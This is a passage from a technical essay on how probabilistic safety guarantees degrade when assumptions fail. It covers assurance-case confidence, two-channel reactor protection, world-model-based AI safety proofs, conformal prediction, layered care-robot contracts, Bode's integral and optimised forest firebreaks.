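An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein. Suppose its manufacturer has proved that the pump never exceeds the prescribed dose, provided that its flow sensor works. It is easy to confuse three probabilities here:

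- the probability that the proof applies, meaning that the sensor works;
- the probability that the conclusion is true, meaning that the pump never exceeds the dose;
- the probability of harm to the patient.

The probability that the pump delivers the right dose is at least as high as the probability that all the premises are true, because a pump with a broken sensor may still deliver the right dose. The probability that the patient is unharmed doesn't follow from the probability that the dose is right. A slight overdose may do no harm, and a nurse who loads the wrong drug can injure a patient even though the pump delivers exactly the prescribed amount.

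To bound the risk of harm, let A mean that all the assumptions hold. Harm occurs either with A or without it, so

P(harm) = P(harm and not A) + P(harm and A) ≤ P(not A) + P(harm, given A).

If the sensor fails in 1% of treatments, and 0.1% of treatments with a working sensor harm the patient, then at most 1.1% of all treatments harm the patient. A stronger proof that rules out all harm while the sensor works would lower this bound only to 1%. With the original proof, a sensor that fails in 0.1% of treatments would lower it to 0.2%. A stronger proof therefore can't lower the bound below the probability that the assumptions fail, unless it needs fewer assumptions or also covers what happens when they fail.

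The real risk may be well below the bound, because a failed assumption doesn't always lead to harm. If one sensor failure in ten hurts the patient, the total risk is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%. A pump that stops safely when its sensor fails lowers the second term without making the sensor more reliable.

Vacuous satisfaction can also distort the probabilities. Suppose a pump's sensor works in only 10% of treatments, and the dose is wrong in half of those. In classical logic, "if the sensor works, the dose is right" is false in only 5% of treatments, so it is 95% probable. But when the sensor works, the probability of a right dose is only 50%. Adams warned in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1965) that the standard treatment of "if" leads to fallacies, and he and Levine instead measure such statements by the conditional probability. Their sum theorem doesn't cover conditionals read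 this way.

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI. The main claim in a safety case rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims and eventually on evidence such as test results.

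Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a framework for such arguments called Assurance 2.0. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) assesses confidence by considering whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, whether the case survives deliberate attempts to refute it, and what risks remain. For the probabilities, Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered Adams's sum, which they call the "sum of doubts", and a product that assumes independence.

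*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) no longer recommends either method for general use. Both give very low confidence for large arguments and almost entirely ignore how an argument is built. The new method takes into account why a claim has several subclaims. The table adapts the paper's example of three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Role of the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
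|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and we don't know how their doubts are related | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 61% |
| All are needed, and each builds on the previous ones | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| They cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the possible problems | weighted average | 86.5% |
| Any one is enough, and we don't know how their doubts are related | the highest of the three | 90% |
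| Any one is enough, and their doubts are independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 99.7% |

(In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidences in the second and third subclaims if the earlier ones are true.)

So the same three numbers can justify anything from 55% to 99.7%. Adams's theorem is enough for the first row and the fifth, where we can argue from the best subclaim. The other rows need more information about how the doubts are related or how the possible problems are divided.

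*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a safety case's claim that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company must detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day, update its safety case within five days, and take the system offline within another day. The estimated confidences in these steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to 115%, so adding them gives no guarantee for the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that each estimate is already conditional on the previous steps succeeding, so the exact answer is the product, 22%.

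Their method can also give odd results. In one example, testing gives them 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives them 90%. If the doubts are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This happens because the multiplication counts the confidence as zero if the two methods turn out to be dependent, although each would still support the claim by itself.

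Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve earlier ways of calculating confidence and showed that all of them can produce implausible results. In one, confidence that a system was safe fell only from 89% to 86% when confidence in the completeness of its hazard list fell from 85% to 0.01%. An average over twenty subclaims can also stay high even if one of them is almost certainly false. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate probabilities only after judging an argument logically sound, and that nobody would accept such a weak subclaim as true.

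This reply works for a subclaim that is obviously weak, but less well for many moderately doubtful ones. Suppose a system faces twenty equally likely hazards, and we are 95% confident that it can handle each. The average, 95%, is the right confidence that it will handle the next hazard. Our confidence that it can handle all twenty is only 36% if the doubts are independent. If they may not be, the doubts sum to 100%, so we have no guaranteed minimum confidence above zero.

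### Software that may be perfect

Probabilities can also show how much a formal proof adds to a system that has a backup. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is much simpler and doesn't depend on software.

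If two complex systems each fail in 1 in 1,000 emergencies, we can't conclude that both fail in only 1 in a million. Some emergencies are harder to handle than others, so a failure of one system makes a failure of the other more likely. When one of the two systems is simple, Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by considering the probability that the simple system is perfect, meaning that it will never fail because of a design fault.

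Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and p_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Both systems can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Perfection doesn't vary from one emergency to the next. If we know both probabilities, learning that the simple system is imperfect therefore tells us nothing more about whether the complex one will fail this time. We can multiply:

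P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The bound is cautious, because it treats an imperfect simple system as if it failed every time the complex one does.

In practice, assessors don't know p_A and p_B, and their doubts about the two may be related. If the complex system fails a test, for instance, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the safety requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared doubts in one term, C:

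P(both fail) ≤ C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are now the assessors' own estimates. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. If P_A is 1 in 1,000 and P_B is 1 in 100, the product is also 1 in 100,000, and the total is 2 in 100,000. If a better proof makes P_B ten times smaller, the total falls only to 1.1 in 100,000. No proof about the simple system can bring it below C.

Even a valid proof doesn't make p_B zero, because the proof is relative to a specification that may itself be wrong.

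The premise of perfection also doesn't allow for small violations. A program with one fault that matters once in a trillion emergencies is imperfect, and the bound treats it like any other imperfect program. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, replaces "perfect" with "quasi-perfect", which also allows a tiny probability of failure. If that probability is at most η, and p_B now means the probability that the simple system isn't even quasi-perfect, the product bound becomes p_A × p_B + η, so tolerating the small violation raises the bound by at most η.

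### Can anyone supply the numbers?

Bloomfield and Rushby report that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) found many engineers sceptical that a nuanced judgement can be "reduced to a number". Numbers can also create false confidence. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on calculated risks that were far too low. But words can mislead too, as when decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

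One way to avoid probabilities is to count resolved doubts. A case would score 7 out of 10 if its authors listed ten reasons for doubt and resolved seven. But the score doesn't show whether the other three are trivial or fatal.

Adams's theorem doesn't assume that the premises are independent, and it needs only an upper limit on each premise's uncertainty. If engineers know only a range for each premise's probability, they can in principle compute the tightest possible limits on the conclusion's probability, although the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this quickly becomes impractical for large problems.

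Some premises have a track record. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* estimates the chance that a program is perfect from how earlier, similar systems performed in operation. A program with a 90% chance of being perfect also has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs.

Rough numbers can also show where more work would help. Reducing the doubt about a fully essential premise by one percentage point lowers Adams and Levine's weighted bound by one point, while the same reduction for a premise with a degree of ½ lowers it by half a point. In a model of software testing by Bloomfield and Rushby, 33% of incorrect programs pass their tests, partly because the standard for judging the results is unreliable. Requiring a specification that is easier to test reduces this to 13%. They say they made up the probabilities, so neither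 percentage describes real software. Engineers can still use the model to find the weak part of the argument, and can vary the numbers to see whether it stays the weakest.

The objection that nobody can list every premise is harder to answer. If a premise is missing, the argument isn't valid as written, and the theorem doesn't apply. Adding a premise such as "nothing else goes wrong" makes the argument valid, but somebody still has to estimate how uncertain that premise is, and the proof doesn't help with that. *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* shows that all of an argument's uncertainty can in principle be moved into its premises this way, but objects that people don't actually argue like that.

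To deal with this, British safety assessors commonly refuse to accept a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, however good the evidence, Littlewood and Rushby report. This limit stops engineers from claiming a failure probability of one in a billion just because every doubt they thought of was tiny. It isn't a measurement of the unknown premises, and it may be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others.

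## What remains of an AI safety proof when its world model is wrong?

A proof that a care robot will never hurt a resident needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how floors, doors and people respond to what the robot does. The proof assumes that this model is correct, but the model contains thousands of smaller assumptions that nobody can check completely.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to base AI safety on such models. They argue that testing can't rule out dangers the testers failed to find, so powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee. Their design has three parts:

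- **World model:** predicts what would happen in the world after any given output of the AI.
- **Safety specification:** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish that the AI's outputs are safe. The guarantee then depends on the world model.

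Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A machine-learned simulator that nobody understands ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics rank higher still. A specification that holds in every possible world, and so needs no model, ranks at the top. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes models with formal guarantees as challenging to construct.

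### Can a flawed model support a guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that every world model will have flaws, and they want the model to include its own uncertainty. When people are too complicated to predict, the model can list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must prove safety for each one.

They also give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) provably meets its specification in the model, it should meet it in reality with probability at least

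(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 1% and 20 steps, the bound is 82% if the 1% limit applies at each step regardless of what happened before, and 80% otherwise. These are the same figures as for the twenty premises at 99%.

Critics doubt that anyone can establish such an ε for the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather analyse specific threats directly. One of his examples is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which he thinks would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

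Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers had a guarantee about the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but that the guarantee did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. If the model's set of possibilities always includes what really happens, anything proved for the whole set also holds in reality.

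This answer is logically sound, but it doesn't explain how engineers can know that the set is large enough. A model that allows every possibility is certain to be correct, but it can't be used to prove anything. Each possibility that engineers exclude makes the proof more useful but adds a way for the model to be wrong. One example in the reply is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it had no proven limit on its error.

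Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model adequately. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. Their stronger argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

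### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, is trying to put these ideas into practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields behind a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI's output through only after verification.

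In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing this plan. AI progressed faster than expected, and an international agreement to use gatekeepers became less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that many of the abilities those specialised models were meant to provide would probably arrive soon anyway.

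ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on controlling physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, including some on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices.

The change makes the world-model problem smaller, because a proof about software needs a description of a processor, which engineers designed to follow a specification, rather than of a hospital ward. It doesn't remove the problem, though. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

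### How a model's errors add up

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ treats a model as either right or wrong at each step, but a model that predicts probabilities is usually slightly off. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance that a resident will accept a glass of water, and the true chance is 68%. The total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event, is then 2 percentage points.

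To see what such an error does to a safety bound, imagine that the model and reality each draw the resident's response from a pack of 100 cards. We can arrange the packs so that 98 cards match. As long as both draw the same matching card, the predicted run and the real run stay identical. They separate at each step with probability at most ε, so within T steps they separate with probability at most

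1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε.

The robot can cause harm in one run but not the other only if the runs have separated. The true probability of harm within T steps therefore differs from the model's by at most Tε. If a verifier proves that the risk in the model over 1,000 steps is at most 1%, and ε is 1 in 100,000, the real risk is at most 2%.

Over a fixed period, the guarantee degrades gracefully, because halving the model's error halves the possible increase in risk. But the bound on that increase grows with time. For example, if the model rules out a hazard that actually has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step, the risk it misses accumulates as the number of steps grows.

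| Steps | Duration at one step per second | Risk in the model | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 0 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 12 days | 0 | 63% |
| 10 million | 116 days | 0 | 99.995% |
| no limit | forever | 0 | 100% |

The last row shows a discontinuity. If the hazard's probability is exactly zero, the robot stays safe forever. If it is any positive number at every step, harm is eventually certain. A guarantee for unlimited time is therefore brittle, while the same guarantee for any fixed number of steps degrades gracefully.

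The loss is still small as a rate, at one expected incident per million steps. That rate may be acceptable if the incident is a spilled glass of water, but not if it is a death.

The co-author's reply to critics suggests letting each policy run only for a limited time, after which the system shuts down unless the verifier approves the policy again. This helps when predictions become less accurate further into the future, but not when the model permanently omits a hazard. If the verifier renews its approval every hour using the same model, each hour adds a risk of 0.36%, and the total still reaches 63% after 12 days. Renewal lowers the risk only if new observations correct the model or lead someone to stop the robot. Run-time monitors can look for such observations, but a hazard that occurs once in a million steps may give no warning.

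### Intervals instead of single numbers

A more cautious model, called an interval Markov model, gives a range for each probability. The chance of moving from one situation to another might be between 0 and one in a million instead of exactly 0. The verifier works backwards from the end of the run. In each situation, it picks the probabilities within the ranges that make harm most likely, then uses the resulting probability of harm to calculate the step before.

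For the hazard in the table, the verifier would then report a risk of up to 0.1% over 1,000 steps instead of 0. If engineers learn enough to narrow the range tenfold, the bound also falls about tenfold. The guarantee over a limited time therefore weakens gradually as uncertainty grows.

Intervals can also give a graded bound without a time limit if the task eventually ends. Suppose a robot delivers a package. At each step it arrives with probability d, crashes with probability h, or keeps going. The probability that it ever crashes is

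h/(h + d).

If d is 0.1 and h is at most one in a million, the risk is at most about 1 in 100,000, however long the delivery takes. A robot that patrols forever has d = 0, so its risk is 0 if h is exactly 0 but jumps to 100% if h is even slightly higher. Any interval for h that includes a positive number therefore gives a bound of 100%.

A range around each known transition also doesn't cover a hazard the model omits. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car turning left across traffic while a pedestrian may be hidden from view. The crossing is most likely empty, but whether the car may accelerate depends on the pedestrian. Better-calibrated probabilities for everything else won't help if the model doesn't represent the hidden pedestrian.

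Engineers can reserve some probability for "anything else" and treat it as harm. Reserving ε at every step gives the bound of Tε again. They still have to justify the value of ε, and they can't use the model to do that for events they haven't thought of.

### When a policy seeks out the errors

The bound of Tε holds only if the model is accurate to within ε in every situation the policy reaches. Tests usually measure the average error over previously recorded situations, which can be far smaller than the largest error in the situations the policy reaches.

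*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe and quick, but the model has no data on the forklifts that drive there.

Suppose the robot has used the shortcut 20 times without a collision, although the real risk is 5% per trip. At that risk, 20 trips in a row would be safe 36% of the time. A model based only on the observed collision rate would put the risk at zero, and a planner using it would send every delivery through the shortcut. An interval model could allow for any risk up to 14%, the highest at which 20 safe trips in a row would still have a 5% chance. A cautious planner would then stay in the corridor if the corridor's risk was well established and below 14%.

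A world model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about the situations a policy favors. Suppose a model of 1,000 routes is exact for 999 of them, each with a small risk, but predicts no risk on the last, where the real risk is 5%. In a test that samples all routes equally, its average error is 0.005%. A robot that chooses routes at random rarely meets the error, but one that always chooses the route with the lowest predicted risk meets it on every trip. In general, if a new policy visits no situation more than k times as often as the test did, the average error under that policy is at most k times the error in the test. Here k is 1,000, and the average error rises from 0.005% to 5%.

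Even purely random errors make the chosen plan look safer than it is. Suppose an AI compares 100 plans that each have a real risk of 1%, and its estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.25% on average. If the AI picks that plan, it reports about a quarter of the real risk, even though its estimates are correct on average. A stronger planner that compares more plans will underestimate the risk by more.

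Delgrange points out that current methods for estimating a model's error often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the system has explored every situation. Both assumptions fail when a policy keeps changing. He proposes updating the error estimates as the robot learns and marking routes with too little data as uncertified. A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps every model that fits the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. This method needs a lot of data, and Delgrange says that extending it to large, changing environments is an open problem.

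*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is safe. Errors in observation, memory or prediction can lead to unsafe decisions and then persist when the system learns from the results.

### World models written by AI

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write models of complicated situations as programs, because people can read the result. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested how well this works, using 410 AI-written models of games and open-ended situations.

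Of 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The language models tended to add things to the games, such as an extra level of bidding. In open-ended situations, most left out things that belonged there, such as a person with a stake in the outcome. The results of checklists about a model's meaning barely changed when its structure did, so these checklists would also have missed many of these errors.

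The verifier can't catch such mistakes, because it computes every safety property from the model. If the model omits an irreversible outcome, even a perfect planner may choose an action that leads to it. But a model can differ from the reference without changing which actions are safe. The study didn't evaluate the policies that planners would derive from these models, so it doesn't show how often the errors would cause harm.

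### Guarantees from past errors

Conformal prediction doesn't need an accurate model because it measures how wrong the model's predictions have been. Suppose a care robot predicts where a resident will be one second from now, and records how far off each prediction was. After 99 predictions, it takes the 90th smallest error, say 30 cm. It then assumes that the resident could be anywhere within 30 cm of the next predicted position.

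This region is guaranteed to contain the resident with probability at least 90% if the 100 errors, including the next one, are "exchangeable", meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next error then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the robot's predictions are poor, but the region is then larger.

Residents change, though. A new drug may make them unsteady, so old errors no longer represent new ones. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2023), Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani work out how much of the guarantee remains. The method can give each past error a weight, for example less weight to older ones. If the target is a failure rate of α, the region contains the true value with probability at least

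1 − α − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ).

Here wᵢ is error i's share of the total weight, which includes a weight of 1 for the new error. The number dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the data and its distribution after error i and the new error are swapped. If the errors are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two errors. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the original guarantee holds.

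Suppose the distribution drifts by at most 0.1 percentage points with each prediction.

| Weights on the 99 past errors | Largest loss from drift | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 9.9 points | 80.1% |
| Falling by 5% with each step back in time | 3.7 points | 86.3% |

The second choice loses less because it relies mainly on recent errors. But it leaves the robot with less evidence, so the region usually must be larger. If the weights fall by 10% or more per step, too little evidence remains for a 90% target, and the region becomes infinite.

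This guarantee degrades gracefully, since the loss is proportional to the drift. Like the bound of Tε, it needs a limit on the drift that must be established separately. If engineers have such a limit, they can also compensate in advance. If the next error comes from a distribution at most 5 percentage points away from that of past errors, the robot can use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th and still achieve 90%. In 2024, Zhao, Hoxha and several co-authors applied a robust method of this kind to monitoring signal temporal logic specifications.

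This method can't guarantee a very low failure rate without enormous amounts of data. To limit the failure rate to one in a million, the robot would need at least 999,999 past errors and a drift well below one in a million. A change of policy can also cause a shift, for example if the robot starts to drive faster and residents step aside sooner. The method doesn't provide an estimate of how large that shift will be.

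### Three layers for a care robot

An AI agent built on a language model has to understand its instructions, recognise its surroundings and move safely. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single safety check can cover all three, because the information needed to check them becomes available at different times. It describes a care-home robot told to visit three rooms before 3 p.m., check on the residents, bring water if needed and disturb nobody who is resting.

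| Layer | When it checks | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | The plan follows the instructions, rules and ethical limits. | It rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. |
| Operational | After the robot observes its surroundings | The robot acts only in conditions for which someone has certified it. | It blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. |
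| Functional | While the robot moves | The robot doesn't collide with anyone or push too hard. | It stops when a resident steps into the corridor. |

Each layer has a contract whose guarantee provides the next layer's assumption. The three guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, for which the paper uses the illustrative values 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The paper gives four expressions, B1 to B4, for the probability that the whole run is safe.

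| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 | 0.770 |
| B2 | B1 plus the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together (0.02 for each of three pairs) | 0.830 |
| B3 | 1 minus the exact probability that at least one layer fails | 0.826 |
| B4 | p_U × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O) = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 0.857 |

B1 is the sum of doubts again: the layers' failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%.

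B2 is an upper bound, although the paper presents it as a better lower bound, because subtracting the overlap of each pair subtracts too much when all three layers fail together. In the example, B2 exceeds the exact value from B3. If t is the probability that all three layers fail together, the exact value is 0.830 − t. The paper assumes t is 0.004, which gives 0.826. If only the pairwise figures are known, t could be as high as 0.02, so the correct lower bound is 0.81.

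B3 and B4 are both exact formulas, so they should agree. They differ here because their inputs are inconsistent. With the failure rates used for B3, the last two factors of B4 would be about 0.916 and 0.949 instead of 0.94 and 0.96, and B4 would also give 0.826.

These corrections don't affect the case for separate layers, and B4 remains useful because each of its factors corresponds to one stage that engineers can test. The example also shows how much one weak layer can lower B1. If worn sensors reduce p_O to 0.75, B1 falls to 0.62, and improving both other layers to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73.

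Getting the real probabilities is harder. Each step of a language-model agent depends on what came before, so standard statistics for independent samples don't apply. If the same language model serves several layers, one misunderstanding can affect all of them. Replacing the model with a newer version requires new measurements. An intruder can also change these probabilities. In one test the paper cites, leading language models missed 12% of undisguised requests outside their permitted field and 71% of disguised ones. The paper assumes a dedicated checker would do better.

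### How far apart are two meanings?

The layered bounds weaken gradually as layers become more likely to fail. If a layer fails one percentage point more often, B1 drops by one point. But each contract by itself is still brittle.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes robust contracts, whose guarantees weaken at most in proportion to the violation of their assumptions. While operating, the robot would track how far conditions have departed from those its designers certified and adjust its guarantees accordingly. Some violations, such as leaving the certified area, would still require it to stop, and sustained drift would require new measurements.

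Engineers can already write such contracts for the functional layer, because speed, force and distance have units. If a robot drives slightly faster than its limit, they can calculate how much closer it might get to someone.

The user layer would need a measure of distance between meanings, which the paper calls an open problem. Counting changed words doesn't measure this distance. "Give her the tablets" and "Don't give her the tablets" differ by one word but require opposite actions, while "Bring the lady in Room 12 a drink" and "Take some water to Mrs Jones" may mean the same thing. Existing methods can certify that a language model is robust to a certain number of changed characters or words, but this doesn't guarantee that it is robust to small changes in meaning.

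A useful measure of the distance between two plans would also have to reflect their consequences. If the robot brings tea instead of water, that is trivial for most residents but dangerous for one who can't swallow thin liquids safely. The distance therefore depends on facts about the residents, which the robot has to get from its world model.

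## What does tolerance cost, and when is it better to stop?

Engineers sometimes have good reasons to choose a brittle guarantee over a graceful one. Tolerating one kind of disturbance can make a system more sensitive to another, and a tolerated fault may go unnoticed for weeks. Software that checks digital signatures, for example, is designed to reject even the smallest violation.

### Bode's integral

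An autopilot that cancels slow gusts may amplify fast ones. Control engineers describe this with the sensitivity function S. At each frequency ω, |S(jω)| is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. A value of 0.1 means feedback cuts the effect to a tenth, and a value of 2 means feedback doubles it.

The engineer Hendrik Bode showed that for many control loops

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0.

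The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces the disturbance and positive where it amplifies it, so the negative and positive parts must cancel. In a 1989 lecture printed as *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can choose where to pile the dirt but can't get rid of it.

*Lecture 16* (Frazzoli, 2011) gives the exact conditions. The system must be linear and have a single feedback loop that is stable when closed. For the integral to be zero, the loop must also be stable without feedback, and its response must fall off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies.

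The draughty room from the input-to-state stability example shows why the last condition matters. If a heater could respond instantly and in proportion to the temperature error, the loop's response would fall off only as 1/ω, and feedback would reduce the draught's effect at every frequency. A real heater takes time to warm up, which makes the response fall off faster, so the integral is zero again. According to Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, the response of practical mechanical systems usually falls off at least as fast as 1/ω.

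Stein argues that a designer can't make the amplification negligible by spreading it over infinitely many frequencies, as theory allows, because real hardware follows its model only up to some limited frequency. Nearly all the amplification has to fit below that limit. Suppose the limit is 40 radians per second. A controller that reduces disturbances tenfold up to 10 radians per second must amplify those between 10 and 40 by a factor of about 2.2, if it spreads the amplification evenly. Extending the tenfold reduction up to 20 raises the factor to 10.

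If a system is unstable and its deviations grow like e^(pt) without feedback, the integral equals πp. This is positive, so the controller must amplify disturbances more than it reduces them. Stein's example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, p was 6 per second, so a deviation doubled about every 0.12 seconds. The hardware was reliable up to about 40 radians per second. Stein calculates that any controller with useful performance had to amplify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75. This left a phase margin of roughly 35°, but the military specification required 45°. Several teams looked for a better controller before they accepted that none existed, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption.

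### The price of a margin

In other designs, tolerance reduces performance. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) consider a cargo loader who chooses from 200 items to maximise the cargo's value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than its labelled weight.

If the loader trusts the labels, the best cargo is worth 5,592. If the cargo must stay within the limit even when every item is 10% too heavy, its value drops by 5.5%, to 5,283. Bertsimas and Sim let the designer choose a number Γ between these extremes. The cargo then stays within the limit as long as at most Γ items are too heavy. This is a threshold guarantee, but it comes with a bound on the risk beyond the threshold. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of overloading is at most about

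1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n),

where n is the number of uncertain weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Γ at about 37, the probability is at most 0.57%, and the cargo loses only 1.54% of its value.

Protection requires giving up so little because independent errors mostly cancel out. If a faulty scale made every label 10% too low, the errors would add up, and only the fully protected cargo would be certain to stay within the limit.

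### A forest designed for the expected sparks

In 1998, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, argued that systems designed to perform well despite expected disturbances become very sensitive to unexpected ones and to flaws in their design. (This is the same Doyle who showed that LQG regulators have no guaranteed margins.)

Carlson and Doyle's main example is a forest on a grid, where each cell either has a tree or is empty. A spark lands somewhere and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. If a forester plants at random and fills more than about 59% of a large grid, many of the trees form one connected cluster, and a single spark can destroy it. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving empty cells as firebreaks. On a 32-by-32 grid, Carlson and Doyle achieved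 yields above 90% with small patches of trees where sparks are common and large patches where sparks are rare.

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) derived the best patch sizes for a simplified version of the model. A patch's area should be proportional to the local spark density raised to the power −2/3, so patches should be 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer.

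Suppose sparks are 1,000 times as common in the eastern half of a forest as in the western half. The table compares three designs that use the same total length of firebreak. All figures are in hectares.

| Design | Patches in the east | Patches in the west | Average fire, sparks as expected | Average fire, sparks equally common everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average yield | 1 | 100 | 1.1 | 50.5 |
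| No patch above 10 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Equal patches | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The first design is the best if the forester's assumption about sparks is right and by far the worst if sparks become equally common everywhere. Its loss still rises smoothly as the assumption fails, but it rises steeply. If 1% of sparks start to land evenly across the forest, the average fire grows from 1.1 to 1.6 hectares. At about 4.5%, equal patches would have been the better choice. A gap in a firebreak also does more damage in the west, where it can turn a fire of 100 hectares into one of 200.

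Newman and colleagues object that maximising the average yield is a poor goal even if the firebreaks are perfect and the sparks land as expected, because it allows occasional disastrous fires. They gave large losses extra weight instead, which on a grid of 128 by 128 cells lowered the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.900 or 0.888, depending on how strongly the designer wanted to avoid large losses. They conjecture that such designs also cope better with gaps and changed sparks, as in the second row of the table, but note that the average yield could fall further in other models.

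The model also doesn't match real forests well. In Newman and colleagues' solution, fires above a given size become 1,000 times rarer when that size increases 100-fold, but in data on real fires they become only about 10 times rarer. Carlson and Doyle warned that their model has little to do with forest management. The model therefore shows how optimisation can create fragility, but not that tolerant systems must be fragile.

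### Faults that pass the health check

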